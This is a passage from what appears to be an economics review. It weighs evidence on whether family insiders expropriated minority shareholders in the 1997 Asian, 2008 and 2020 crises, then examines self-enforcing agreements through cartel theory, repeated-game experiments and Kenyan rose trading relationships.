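Wiwattanakantang (2001) found that Thai firms with a controlling shareholder had better accounting performance than those without one, and that family-controlled firms did better too. This is evidence against the idea that family control is harmful in itself. Her explanation for part of the result, which fits the theory well, is that Thai families seldom used pyramids, so their interests were closer to those of the other shareholders.

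Firms performed worse, however, when their controlling owners also held top management posts, especially when those owners held less than half of the firm. Such owners could take money from the firm themselves and would bear less than half of the loss. Even in Thailand, then, minority shareholders looked more exposed in some firms than in others. The study covers profitability and does not show whether the more exposed firms fared worse after the baht collapsed.

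Chang (2003) raises a more general objection. He found that performance explained ownership at chaebol firms, and not the reverse. A simple regression on his data showed the usual link between a wide wedge and poor performance, but when he jointly estimated an equation for each direction, ownership no longer explained performance.

Using ownership data from before the crisis only partly solves this problem. It rules out the possibility that families changed their stakes because of the crash. But a family could have used inside information years earlier to buy into its sound affiliates, while keeping only small stakes in the weak ones. The weak affiliates would then have fallen further in the crisis even if the family took nothing from them.

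Lemmon and Lins's pre-crisis test provides some evidence against the possibility that families sorted their firms by quality. If they had, the firms with a wedge would probably have been falling behind already in 1995 and 1996, and Lemmon and Lins found no sign of that. The test doesn't rule out sorting, because a boom can keep weak firms afloat, and a family might know which of its firms couldn't survive a recession long before that showed in the share price.

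Claessens and Fan report that Chang argued chaebol families moved profits between affiliates through internal deals, as well as choosing which affiliates to own. He objects to using a regression on ownership to estimate the size of the harm, because the same family decides both what it owns and where the profits go.

### What each study can show

The studies differ in what they measured and when, and only some of them cover the crisis itself.

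| Study | Sample | Main result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitton | 398 large firms in five countries; returns, June 1997 to August 1998 | Better returns with good disclosure, large outside owners and a single line of business | Investors favoured firms that were easier to monitor; not why |
| Lemmon and Lins | 800 firms in eight countries; returns and Tobin's Q, before and during the crisis | Returns 10–20 points lower at exposed firms; no different trend before | Exposed firms lost more value once the crisis began; not that insiders took more |
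| Baek, Kang and Park | Korean firms; change in share value during the crisis | Larger falls with a wedge, smaller with foreign owners and good disclosure | The pattern holds within one legal system |
| Kim and Lee | 590 Korean firms; returns to August 1998, profits for 1997 and 1998 | Ownership explains returns better than profits | Prices may have reflected investors' fears more than actual losses |
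| Hanazaki and Liu | Surviving firms in five countries; profits, 1994 to 2000 | Votes and wedge go with lower profits after 1997 | Little, unless the estimates separate out the recession |
| Joh (2003) | About 5,800 Korean firms; profits before the crisis | Wedge more harmful in years of slow growth | The link with bad times is older than the crash, but rests on few years |
| Wiwattanakantang | Thai firms; accounting performance | Better performance with a controlling shareholder, worse if he also manages the firm | Family control is not harmful in itself |
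| Chang | About 400 Korean chaebol firms; performance and ownership estimated together | Performance explains ownership, not the reverse | A link between ownership and value need not mean that ownership caused the difference |

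## Was expropriation the cause, or do other explanations fit?

Firms with exposed minority shareholders lost more of their value in the crisis, but this could have happened even if insiders took no more than before. Those firms may have had more debt, or investors may have started to worry about problems that were years old. The recovery helps separate these explanations, because permanently lost value should not return when the economy improves. In South Korea, firms with a wide wedge fell slightly further than others and then rebounded more strongly. Expropriation that rises in bad times and stops in good ones would produce this pattern, but so would greater risk. The difference between the two groups was small compared with the fall in both.

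### Old weaknesses, debt and panic

Investors may have paid little attention to governance until the crisis, as Kim and Lee suggested, and then marked down shares in the firms where insiders had always taken the most. An investor who learned in 1997 that a family was diverting a fifth of the profits would still know it in 1999, so those firms should have kept their larger discount during the recovery, unless investors stopped paying attention again.

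Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Which Capitalism*, explain how investors could know about a weakness, invest anyway and then leave in a hurry. They describe Asian economies as relationship-based, meaning that power and personal ties replaced contracts. Such a system works well when courts are weak and capital is scarce. But it suppresses the price signals that show where money is most useful, so it is likely to waste a large inflow from abroad. Foreign investors had few contractual rights and little influence over borrowers. Because they knew their money might be wasted, they kept their claims short-term so that they could withdraw. Both sides gained from this arrangement in normal times, but a shock could easily end it.

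This account doesn't require insiders to take anything, since waste alone would give investors a reason to leave. It also suggests that the firms hit hardest should have been those whose lenders could quickly withdraw their loans. That fits Baek, Kang and Park's finding that Korean firms lost more if they borrowed heavily from their main bank.

Debt could explain both a deeper fall and a stronger rebound. Take two firms with assets of 100, one owing 60 and the other 40. If the assets lose a quarter of their value, the first firm's shares fall from 40 to 15, or 62.5%, while the second firm's fall from 60 to 35, or 42%. If the assets then recover to 90, the first firm's shares double and the second firm's rise by 43%. Badly governed firms tended to have more debt, so controlling for the debt ratio helps, but two firms with the same ratio can have very different amounts of dollar-denominated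 debt.

In the panic account, investors drove prices below what the firms were worth. Radelet and Sachs (1998) pointed out that all five crisis economies had only partly liberalised their financial systems. The partial reforms left them with growing short-term foreign debt, rapidly expanding bank credit and inadequate supervision, which made them vulnerable to a sudden withdrawal of capital.

A panic would explain why share prices recovered, but not why they fell further at firms more exposed to expropriation. If foreigners drove prices down by selling in a hurry, prices should have fallen most at the firms with the most foreign shareholders. Baek, Kang and Park found smaller falls at Korean firms in which unaffiliated foreigners held large stakes. This is only moderate evidence against the panic explanation, because an investor with a large stake may be slower to sell than a fund with a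 small one.

### Lost favours in Malaysia

Some firms had political connections that they could lose. In *Cronyism and capital controls*, Johnson and Mitton (2002) studied 424 Malaysian firms, representative of those on the main board of the Kuala Lumpur exchange. They counted a firm as connected if a book by Gomez and Jomo, researched before the crisis, linked its officers or major shareholders to a leading politician. The politicians were mainly Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, his deputy Anwar Ibrahim and the former finance minister Daim Zainuddin.

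Connected firms lost an estimated $60 billion in market value from July 1997 to August 1998. Johnson and Mitton attribute about 9% of this, or $5.4 billion, to a fall in the value of the connections themselves, since a government in trouble has fewer subsidies and privileges to hand out. Having a connection was associated with about the same fall in a firm's share price as a debt-to-assets ratio 50 to 60 percentage points higher. This is a large effect, since the median firm's ratio was only 23.3%.

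In September 1998 Mahathir dismissed Anwar and imposed capital controls, which restricted the movement of money in and out of Malaysia. Firms connected to Mahathir gained an estimated $5 billion in market value that month, and Johnson and Mitton attribute about 32% of that gain to the firms' connections. Firms connected to Anwar had no comparable gain. Over the next year, Mahathir's associates took over some of those firms, and the owners of the others switched allegiance to him.

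It is unlikely that connected firms were simply riskier than others, because when Anwar fell, the firms connected to him missed the gains that went to those connected to Mahathir. According to Gomez and Jomo, an owner's choice of patron depended mostly on chance friendships. Kamaruddin Jaafar, for example, who had an interest in Setron, had been at school with Anwar. Johnson and Mitton found no sign that one patron was worth more than the other before the crisis.

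Losing political favours differs from expropriation because it hurts the controlling family along with the outside shareholders. If connected firms also tend to have poor governance, a study that leaves out political connections will attribute some of the damage from lost favours to expropriation. The two can overlap, because a favour may be permission to treat outside shareholders badly, as with UEM's waiver from the takeover rules. A family that loses its subsidies may also take more from its firms to make up for the loss.

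Even among connected firms, lost favours account for only 9% of the loss. Favours would explain the recovery only where governments restored them. Malaysia's government seems to have done so, but this explanation is less likely for South Korea, whose rescue loans came with conditions meant to reform its banks.

### Losses hidden during the boom

A crisis can also expose losses that insiders hid years earlier. In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, Povel, Singh and Winton (2007) studied firms that inflate their published figures. In their model, investors decide whether checking a firm more closely is worth the cost.

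A simplified example shows why fraud is easiest in fairly good times. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130 at a sound firm but only 60 at a weak one, and an investor can pay 4 to find out which kind a firm is. Let p be the proportion of sound firms among those with good reports. An investor who funds all of these firms without checking earns an average of 70p − 40 per firm. One who checks them all and funds only the sound ones earns an average of 30p − 4 per firm checked. Checking is therefore more profitable when p is below 90%, provided there are enough sound firms to cover its cost. Above 90%, investors trust the reports, and a weak firm can raise money with a false one.

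If checking cost only 2, investors would keep checking until p reached 95%, so fraud would succeed only in even better times. Povel and colleagues reach the same conclusion about cheaper monitoring. In a very strong boom, however, investors will fund even weak firms that report honestly, so these firms have less need to lie. In bad times investors check more carefully, which makes fraud harder. Fraud therefore peaks towards the end of a boom and comes to light in the bust that follows.

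Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, found that fraud among companies selling shares to the public for the first time was more common when investors were optimistic about a company's industry, but less common when they were extremely optimistic. Monitoring by investors and pay that rewarded executives for short-term results were both part of the reason.

In Asia, this would mean that much of the damage came before July 1997 and that the crisis revealed it. Johnson and colleagues suggested almost the reverse timing, with insiders taking more once returns had fallen. But the two explanations describe different acts, and one family could commit both by exaggerating profits in 1996 to sell shares at a high price and then draining the firm in 1998.

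The firm-level results from the crisis do little to separate expropriation from misreported profits. Mitton found that firms with Big Six auditors had better returns, which fits either explanation, since a strict auditor makes it harder both to lie about profits and to hide a transfer. Lemmon and Lins found no difference in trend between exposed and other firms before the crisis, but we would also expect this if financial statements had hidden the losses. The recovery is a better test, because there is no reason to expect a firm whose past profits turn out to be false to regain the value it lost.

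### The Korean rebound

Bae and colleagues used the recovery to test their model, in which insiders divert more when investment opportunities are poor and less when opportunities improve. They compared share returns at 608 Korean firms during the crisis and after it. The table gives the average returns and the value they imply for 100 invested before the crisis.

| | Firms with a wide wedge | Firms with a narrow wedge |
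|---|---|---|
| Loss in the crisis | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Gain in the recovery | 158.7% | 123.6% |
| Value of 100 after the crisis | 26.5 | 31.8 |
| Value of 100 after the recovery | 68.6 | 71.1 |

The last row is approximate, because multiplying two average returns does not give exactly what the average firm returned over both periods.

Share prices fell 68.2% at the other firms and only 5.3 points more at firms with a wide wedge. That difference is about 7% of the wide-wedge firms' total loss. By the end of the crisis, the same amount invested in their shares would have been worth about a sixth less than in the others'. This could matter a great deal to an investor choosing between firms, but it can't explain why Korean shares as a whole collapsed. However, as in the earlier studies, the comparison misses any rise in expropriation common to both groups.

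The gap is also smaller than the 10 to 20 points Lemmon and Lins found, but they studied a narrower group of firms and controlled for other differences, while the Korean figures are simple averages.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern of larger falls and larger rebounds at badly governed firms among 598 firms from other Asian economies and 302 Latin American firms around Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The Latin American result can't be due to something peculiar to Asia in 1997. But the Argentine crisis also involved a currency collapse and heavy foreign debt, so greater debt at badly governed firms could explain the pattern in both regions.

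### Why would prices recover if the money was gone?

An economic recovery will not make a family return any money it has taken from its firm. But Bae and colleagues argue that better opportunities give the family a reason to stop diverting money, so outside shareholders can expect a larger part of future profits.

Suppose a firm is expected to earn 10 a year and investors value its shares at ten times the profits they expect to share in, or 100. In a bad year, the family that controls the firm takes half the profit, or 5. If investors think this will happen every year, the shares fall to 50. Once the family has a reason to stop, the shares can return to about 95, which is 100 less the 5 the family keeps.

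This explanation works only for losses that stop. When a firm has paid too much for an affiliate's shares or sold its best factory cheaply to the family, better prospects do not undo the damage. The Korean averages give a rough idea of how much of the extra fall was permanent. If firms with a wide wedge had recovered only at the same rate as the others, 100 invested in them before the crisis would have been worth 59.3 by the end of the recovery. It was actually worth 68.6, compared with 71.1 at the other firms. About four-fifths of the gap that a permanent loss would have left had therefore closed, so most of the extra fall was temporary.

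That is strong evidence that investors had not merely discovered old weaknesses or fraud. It also suggests that asset stripping was not the main reason for the difference between the two groups.

This pattern is much weaker evidence against ordinary risk. Suppose shares in firms with a wide wedge always move 1.17 times as much as other firms' shares, measured in logarithms so that a fall and the rise that reverses it count as equal. Given how the other firms performed, the wide-wedge shares would have lost 73.8% in the crisis and gained 156% in the recovery. They actually lost 73.5% and gained 158.7%. A constant difference in volatility therefore accounts for both the loss and the gain without expropriation.

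More volatile shares don't show that risk is the right explanation, because insiders who take more from a firm in bad times would themselves make its shares more volatile. A better test is whether the shares were already more volatile before the crisis, when insiders had less reason to change how much they took. Lemmon and Lins's result held after they controlled for risk, which favours expropriation to some extent, but their controls may have missed risks that appear only in a crisis.

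Propping could also produce the rebound. When prices were at their lowest, investors did not know which families would rescue their firms and which would strip them. If a family then put in its own money, or just didn't take any out, its firm's shares would recover. The most exposed firms would rebound most because investors had feared most for them. Their larger fall would then reflect expropriation that investors expected but that mostly never happened. Share prices alone can't show whether insiders took money and then stopped, or never took more in the first place.

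South Korea's 1999 board reform may also have helped shareholders. The benefit should have been largest for those most at risk of expropriation, even if expected returns had stayed low. But the reform cannot explain the rebound in Latin America.

### Family firms in 2008

The global financial crisis of 2008 provided a new test with a much larger sample. *Does Family Control Matter* (Lins, Volpin and Wagner, 2013) compared 8,584 non-financial firms in 35 countries outside the United States. It used ownership data from December 2006, when few people expected a crisis. A firm counted as family-controlled if a family had at least 25% of the votes, directly or through a chain of companies. Families controlled 11% of the firms, other large shareholders controlled 25%, and 64% had no controlling owner.

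From mid-August 2008 to mid-March 2009, the median firm's shares lost 41%. After controlling for country, industry and firm characteristics, Lins and colleagues found that returns were 1.7 percentage points lower at family firms than at firms with no controlling owner, and 2.3 points higher at firms with a large shareholder other than a family. Family control, rather than large shareholders in general, was therefore the problem for outside investors. The effect was again small compared with the market's overall fall.

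Lins and colleagues tested the risk explanation more thoroughly than the Asian studies discussed here. They matched family firms with firms that had no controlling owner but looked similar before the crisis, and the family firms' returns were 2.7 to 5.4 points lower. Adjusting returns for risk with seven different models gave much the same result. Each extra ten percentage points of debt relative to assets also went with returns about 1.4 points lower, but the estimates for family firms already accounted for debt.

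The most likely reason family firms performed worse is that they cut investment more. They reduced annual capital spending by 0.52% of assets relative to other firms, or about 14% of what the median firm spent. Share prices also fell more at firms that made larger cuts, which suggests some of the lost investment would have been worthwhile. Lins and colleagues estimate that these cuts explain about a third of the family firms' poor performance. Family firms were no more reluctant than others to lay off workers, so loyalty to employees doesn't seem to be the reason.

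Lower investment fits the expropriation theory, in which an insider leaves less money in the business when returns fall. It also fits the explanation Lins and colleagues prefer, that the family is keeping cash in the firm so it can survive. A controlling family often has most of its wealth in its firms, while an outside shareholder can invest in many. The family may therefore give up good projects to avoid bankruptcy, which harms the other shareholders even though the family has not taken anything from them.

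The data on cash and dividends don't show which explanation is right. Relative to other firms, family firms' cash should have grown if they saved the money they did not invest, and their dividends should have grown if they paid it out. Lins and colleagues found no significant difference in either. But they estimated a relative increase in cash of 0.3% of assets, with a margin of error that included both zero and the full 0.52% that the firms did not invest.

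Business groups provide more direct evidence of a conflict. When one firm in a family group was badly hit, the group's healthier firms cut investment more than firms in family groups with no badly hit member. They also cut more than firms in non-family groups with a badly hit member. This suggests that families used healthy firms to protect weak ones, at the expense of the healthy firms' outside shareholders. However, the samples are small, with 15 to 66 healthy firms depending on how "badly hit" is defined. Lins and colleagues also measured the investment cuts but not any transfers of money between the firms.

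Family firms did worse than firms without a controlling owner only if they had plenty of cash, high free cash flow or accounts that followed local standards instead of international ones. Investors seem to have worried most where a family had money to divert or could easily hide what it did. Plentiful cash should have made a firm safer in a credit crisis, so financial weakness does not easily explain why cash-rich family firms did worse.

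The results across countries are less favourable to the theory. Lins and colleagues found that family control hurt returns in emerging markets but had no significant negative effect in developed ones. But weak protection had no consistent effect when they compared countries by measures of shareholder rights, securities law and the rule of law. They point out that the 2008 crisis may have been more severe in countries with good governance, which would hide an effect of weak protection.

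The estimate for family firms was positive but not statistically significant in Indonesia, the Philippines and South Korea when each country was considered separately. Lins and colleagues note that evidence on South Korea in 1997 is also mixed. Almeida and Kim found that belonging to a chaebol helped firms on balance in that crisis, while Baek, Kang and Park found that family control hurt firms.

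The 2008 study also cannot test the wedge, because its data cover votes but not cash-flow rights.

Another study of the 2008 crisis, *The Global Financial Crisis, Family Control, and Dividend Policy*, concluded that East Asia's governance reforms after 1997 did not appear to have constrained family firms. If so, the countries that adopted them had gained little protection by 2008.

### The pandemic crash of 2020

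Share prices fell sharply again when Covid-19 spread in early 2020, but family control did not have the same effect everywhere. *Family Ownership During the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Amore, Quarato and Pelucco, 2020) found that Italian listed firms with controlling family shareholders did significantly better than others, the opposite of the average result for 2008. In China, *Can the Market Recognize the Value of the Corporate Governance Mechanism* found that neither concentrated ownership nor the proportion of independent directors significantly affected how far share prices fell, but that firms not owned by the state did better.

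The Italian result from 2020 suggests that insiders in family firms do not always take more from outside shareholders when expected returns fall. One explanation is that investors expected the pandemic to be temporary, which in Friedman and colleagues' model would give families a reason to support their firms. The Asian crisis and the 2008 crisis may have looked more likely to do lasting damage.

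But the Italian and Chinese results provide little evidence about the wedge between votes and cash-flow rights. Many Italian families may own a large share of the profits of the firms they control, in which case they have little to gain by taking from those firms. A closer test of the Asian findings would need to compare firms by the size of the wedge, as Bae and colleagues did, but over both the 2020 crash and the recovery.

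### The explanations compared

The table sets each explanation against the two main results from share prices, together with the other evidence that bears on it most.

| Explanation | Larger falls at exposed firms | Larger rebounds at exposed firms | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders took more in bad times | Expected | Expected if they diverted income and then stopped | Investors punished cash-rich family firms in 2008, but Italian family firms did better in 2020 |
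| Investors noticed old weaknesses | Expected | Not expected, unless they stopped paying attention | Korean ownership explained returns better than profits |
| Exposed firms were riskier or had more debt | Expected | Expected | Extra volatility of 17% reproduces the Korean averages, but controls for risk did not remove the effect in 1997 or 2008 |
| Investors panicked | Not expected, unless they sold exposed firms first | Expected where prices had fallen too far | Korean firms with large foreign shareholders fell less |
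| Connected firms lost favours | Expected if exposed firms were also connected | Expected only where favours returned | About 9% of connected Malaysian firms' losses |
| The crisis revealed earlier fraud | Expected | Not expected | Fraud was more common when investors were optimistic |
| Investors feared expropriation that did not happen | Expected | Expected | Some owners rescued their firms, but Korean insiders also gained from unfair deals |

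## Do agents defect most when a relationship loses value?

An agent has more reason to cheat a partner when their relationship loses value, unless the gain from cheating has shrunk just as much. A crisis can reduce both, which is one reason economists disagree about whether agreements break down in good times or in bad. In experiments, people cooperate less when they expect to interact less in the future. During a severe but brief disruption, however, Kenyan rose growers gave up money to protect their relationships with buyers.

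The theory behind the Asian evidence doesn't answer the question by itself. The models of Johnson and colleagues and of Bae and colleagues cover only one period, so the insider has no later dealings with shareholders to lose. Using these models as evidence about relationships requires assuming that the insider cares what shareholders will do later and that shareholders have something to withhold. Shareholders who have already paid for their shares have little to withhold, except money the firm may want to raise in future.

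If returns are poor this year but everyone expects them to recover next year, the insider in a one-period model takes more this year. But an agent who would lose a profitable relationship by taking more still has almost as much to lose as before, so he may well stay honest.

### What keeps an agent honest without a court?

Defection means breaking the terms of a relationship for an immediate gain. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) argued that when no outsider enforces an agreement, a party stops keeping it if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what he expects to gain by continuing. That present value is the continuation value, which also determined whether the insider in Friedman and colleagues' model rescued his firm. Telser opened a book chapter of the same title with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word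 once doing so is against his interest and his reasons for giving it have gone.

Economists soon applied the same reasoning to ordinary business conduct. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, work in the early 1980s showed that prices above the competitive level give a firm a reason to maintain quality, and that high wages induce workers to work hard. In both cases, the agent has more to lose if caught cheating. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, showed that reputations inside a firm can sustain unwritten agreements between an employer and a worker, even without a reputation in the wider labour market.

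Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, studied informal agreements within and between firms. They found that ownership changes each side's temptation to break its word. An independent supplier, for example, can sell his goods to a higher bidder. An employee can't sell the goods he makes, but his employer may refuse to pay a promised bonus. Both sides need a reason to continue, as Brown, Falk and Fehr point out, so an agreement can fail even if it is still very valuable to one of them.

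In a simple version of the theory, an agent can gain T by defecting today, after which the relationship ends. If he stays honest, he gains g in every later year, compared with what he would earn without the relationship. He gives next year's gain a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to a gain today. The following year's gain gets a weight of δ², and so on. The continuation value is therefore δg + δ²g + δ³g + ..., which adds up to gδ/(1−δ), and the agent stays honest if:

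T ≤ gδ/(1−δ)

When δ is 0.9, the continuation value is nine times the yearly gain. The table shows what the agent does when he can gain 30 by defecting and when he can gain 15.

| Yearly gain g | Weight on next year δ | Continuation value | If T is 30 | If T is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 45 | stays honest | stays honest |
| 3 | 0.9 | 27 | defects | stays honest |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20 | defects | stays honest |

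The weight δ reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that the relationship will survive. Suppose he values a guaranteed payment next year at 95% of the same payment today, and thinks the firm has a 95% chance of surviving each year. Then δ is about 0.9. If the chance of survival drops to 84%, δ drops to about 0.8 and the continuation value falls by more than half. The yearly gain would have to fall from 5 to 2.2 to reduce the continuation value as much. Fear that a firm will fail can therefore tempt an agent to defect more than a fairly large drop in its profits would.

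The last column shows why a loss of value need not lead to defection. If a crisis halves what the agent can take, he stays honest in both cases where he would otherwise have defected. In the first row, the continuation value is 1.5 times the larger temptation, so he would defect only if it fell by more than a third relative to T.

### Booms and slumps in cartels

Cartels are a useful test of this reasoning because firms that secretly fix prices can't ask a court to enforce the deal. Each firm can gain by undercutting the others, at the risk of starting a price war.

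Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that firms are often most tempted to cheat when demand is high. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, agreed that cheating pays most in a boom but concluded that firms find it hardest to collude in a recession. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms cannot use this year's demand to predict later demand, so a boom raises the gain from cheating without changing the value of continued collusion. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, expectations change over the business cycle, and when firms expect demand to fall, a price war would cost them little in lost future profits.

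A small example can produce both results. Two firms share a market equally, and either can take the whole market for a year by slightly undercutting the other. The gain from cheating therefore equals the profit the firm would have earned that year by cooperating. A price war then permanently eliminates both firms' profits. With a discount factor δ of 0.6, the continuation value is 1.5 times the yearly profit each firm expects in later years.

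| Situation | Profit this year | Profit in later years | Gain from cheating | Continuation value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | cartel holds |
| Passing boom | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 | firms cheat |
| Passing slump | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | cartel holds |
| Lasting slump, about to begin | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | firms cheat |
| Lasting slump, already here | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | cartel holds |

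The firms cheat when current profits are high compared with the profits they expect later. They have the same incentive to cheat near the end of a boom as just before a slump, because in both cases they expect profits to halve. Once profits have settled at the lower level, the relationship is worth half as much as it was under steady demand, but the gain from cheating has also halved, so the firms cooperate again.

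Insiders in Asia may have been most tempted to take money from their firms in the second half of 1997, when many firms still had cash from the boom but their owners had learned that the next few years would be much worse. UEM, for example, had plenty of cash when it bought its Renong shares that November. By mid-1998 there may have been less to take. The share-price studies can't test this because they treat the crisis as a single period.

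Firms that foresee the temptation can also reduce it by cutting their price. In the passing boom, the two firms could cut it until each earned 15 instead of 20. The gain from cheating would then be 15, no more than the continuation value, and the cartel would just survive. Rotemberg and Saloner expect a well-run cartel to do this, so their model predicts lower prices in booms without anyone breaking the agreement. They found the model consistent with the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, and with how cement prices moved over the business cycle.

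Limits on what firms can produce may change the result again. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction can fail if capacity is small enough, because profits during a price war then rise and fall with demand too. Suppose growing demand raises a firm's yearly profit in the cartel from 10 to 12, and its profit in a price war from 0 to 5. The gain from keeping the cartel going then drops from 10 to 7. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose their capacity. They found that, for the same current demand, prices are generally lower in booms than in recessions if capacity is expensive enough, and higher if it is cheap enough.

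Evidence from real industries does not decide between the theories. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions among industries dominated by a few firms. But industries with high profit margins behaved more countercyclically, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts. *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle* (Khan and Strathearn, 2018) uses antitrust filings as a test. Its model, in which changes in demand persist and an authority polices cartels, predicts more collusion in booms than in recessions. Because cartels hide what they do, researchers usually have to infer defection from prices, much as they did in Asia.

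### Laboratory tests of the chance of continuing

In a laboratory, researchers can observe defection directly and set how much the future is worth to participants. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 undergraduates play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for money. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if both defect.

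In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die determined after each round whether the pair would play again. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, depending on the game. In the other sessions, players knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the games with the die. No two players met in more than one game, so nobody could punish a partner in a later game.

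Once players had some practice, they cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half and 38% when it was three quarters. Comparison with games of fixed length shows that the chance of another round raised cooperation beyond any effect of game length. In the first round, 46% of players cooperated when a die determined the length of the game and the average was four rounds, compared with 35% when they knew there would be exactly four. By the fourth and last round of the fixed games, only 11% cooperated, about the same as in single-round games.

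Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, which allow a close test of the condition for honesty. Defecting against a partner who cooperated gained a player an extra 35 points in one version and 25 in the other. In both versions, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points more per round than mutual defection. The next table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Continuation value | Both cooperated, T = 35 | Both cooperated, T = 25 |
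|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 1/2 | 30 | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| 3/4 | 90 | 20.7% | 25.6% |

When the chance of another round was one half, the continuation value of 30 was too low to deter a gain of 35 but high enough to deter a gain of 25. Joint cooperation was about six times as common when the gain was 25. This is strong evidence that people weigh the gain from defecting against the value of future rounds, rather than just considering how long they expect to play.

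However, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds even when the continuation value was 90, far above either temptation. Cooperation is possible when the condition holds, but a player who expects his partner to defect should still defect. A relationship can therefore break down from mistrust while it is still well worth keeping.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports a later experiment in which each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Where the payoffs and the chance of continuing made cooperation unsustainable in theory, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. Beginners may therefore cooperate even when they have no selfish reason to, but they tend to stop as they play more games.

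Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Dal Bó reports that Roth and Murnighan found first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 30% to 36% as the chance of continuing rose. When they tried twelve other versions of the game, cooperation rose from 18% to 37% and then fell to 29%. In both experiments, though, the subjects played against the experimenter and their pay was not proportional to their points, so Dal Bó's results deserve more weight.

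None of these games quite reproduces a relationship that loses value. In the die games, each pair had the same chance of continuing after every round, so Dal Bó compared relationships with different prospects rather than following one whose prospects got worse. The four-round games come closer, because fewer rounds remained after each one. Cooperation in them fell by 24 percentage points between the first round and the last. But it also fell by 12 points over the first four rounds of the comparable die games, where the expected number of remaining rounds stayed the same. That fall occurred partly because players punished partners who had defected. Perhaps half of the fall in the four-round games was therefore unrelated to the approaching end.

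### Kenyan rose growers and their buyers

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, studied agreements with much more money at stake. Kenyan growers sell roses through auctions in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers, mostly wholesalers. Courts are little help in direct sales because roses spoil quickly. A buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the flowers arrived in poor condition, and the grower can't prove otherwise. Only 32 of the 74 growers surveyed had a written contract with their main buyer, and most of those contracts left out quantities, quality and delivery dates.

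The auctions can be used to estimate what a relationship is worth. Suppose a grower has promised 1,000 roses at €0.10 each, and the auction price rises to €0.25. The buyer could gain €100 by taking the roses and not paying. The grower could gain €150 by selling them at the auction instead. These gains total €250, the value of the roses at the auction price. A different contract price would change how the €250 is split between the two sides, but not the total. If neither side cheats, the relationship must be worth at least €250 to the two combined.

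Macchiavello and Morjaria made this calculation for the week of each season when the temptation was greatest, which was the week of Valentine's Day for about 40% of relationships. Using customs records for 189 relationships, they found that the average relationship was worth at least 3.84 times its average weekly sales.

They then tested whether this value limited how much growers and buyers were willing to trade. If it did, an unexpected 10% rise in the auction price should have led growers and buyers to trade about 10% fewer roses, to keep the total temptation to defect constant. The estimated reduction was 9.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high. Growers and buyers seem to have responded to the larger temptation by trading less, much as Rotemberg and Saloner's cartels cut their prices in a boom.

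Macchiavello and Morjaria studied what rose growers did during the ethnic violence of January 2008, which followed a disputed election. Firms in the affected regions temporarily lost half their workers on average and couldn't fill all their orders. Growers cut their auction sales by about 50% but their direct sales by only about 16%, even though auction prices were higher than what most direct buyers paid. A grower who cared only about that month's income would have sent his remaining roses to the auctions. Some growers also paid more overtime or set up camps to keep threatened workers near the farm.

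The study is good evidence that people under pressure will give up immediate income to protect a valuable relationship, but it does not show what they do when the relationship loses value. The violence was short, and according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the industry's sales had returned to their previous volume by the next season. The growers were in a temporary slump, and the theory predicts little defection in that case.

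Relationships between growers and buyers became more valuable with age, but deliveries during the violence were most reliable in relationships of middling age. Reliability increased up to about 500 past shipments and then declined. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by how much buyers still had to learn about a grower's reliability. After only a few dozen shipments, a buyer might take a missed delivery as a sign that the grower was unreliable, but the relationship was not yet worth much effort to save. After several hundred, it was worth a great deal and the buyer could still lose faith. After more than 500, the buyer trusted the grower enough to forgive a failure, so the grower could miss a delivery with little risk to the relationship.

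### When does a loss of value lead to defection?

Given the Kenyan result, the condition for honesty should include only the part of a relationship's value that defection would destroy. If the other side will forgive a breach or never discover it, even a very valuable relationship does little to prevent one. A large fall in its value would then do little to encourage defection, because that value was not keeping the agent honest.

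The agent's alternatives also matter. A recession may reduce what a supplier earns from his main customer but reduce what he could earn elsewhere by even more. He is then worse off but has more reason to keep the customer. A relationship is more likely to break down when it loses value and the alternatives do not, as when one firm is failing in a healthy industry.

Surprise also makes defection more likely. If both sides can see a decline coming, they can promise each other less and keep those promises. Halac (2012) points out that in most of the theory the parties always honour their agreements, because everyone knows the relationship's value and nobody promises more than it can support. But real firms sometimes break their word, and she cites First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses, and IBM, which gave up its unwritten policy of no layoffs in the 1990s.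 She therefore studied relationships whose value is not known to both sides. A partner who doesn't know that the other has lost interest in the relationship's future will go on trusting him with too much.

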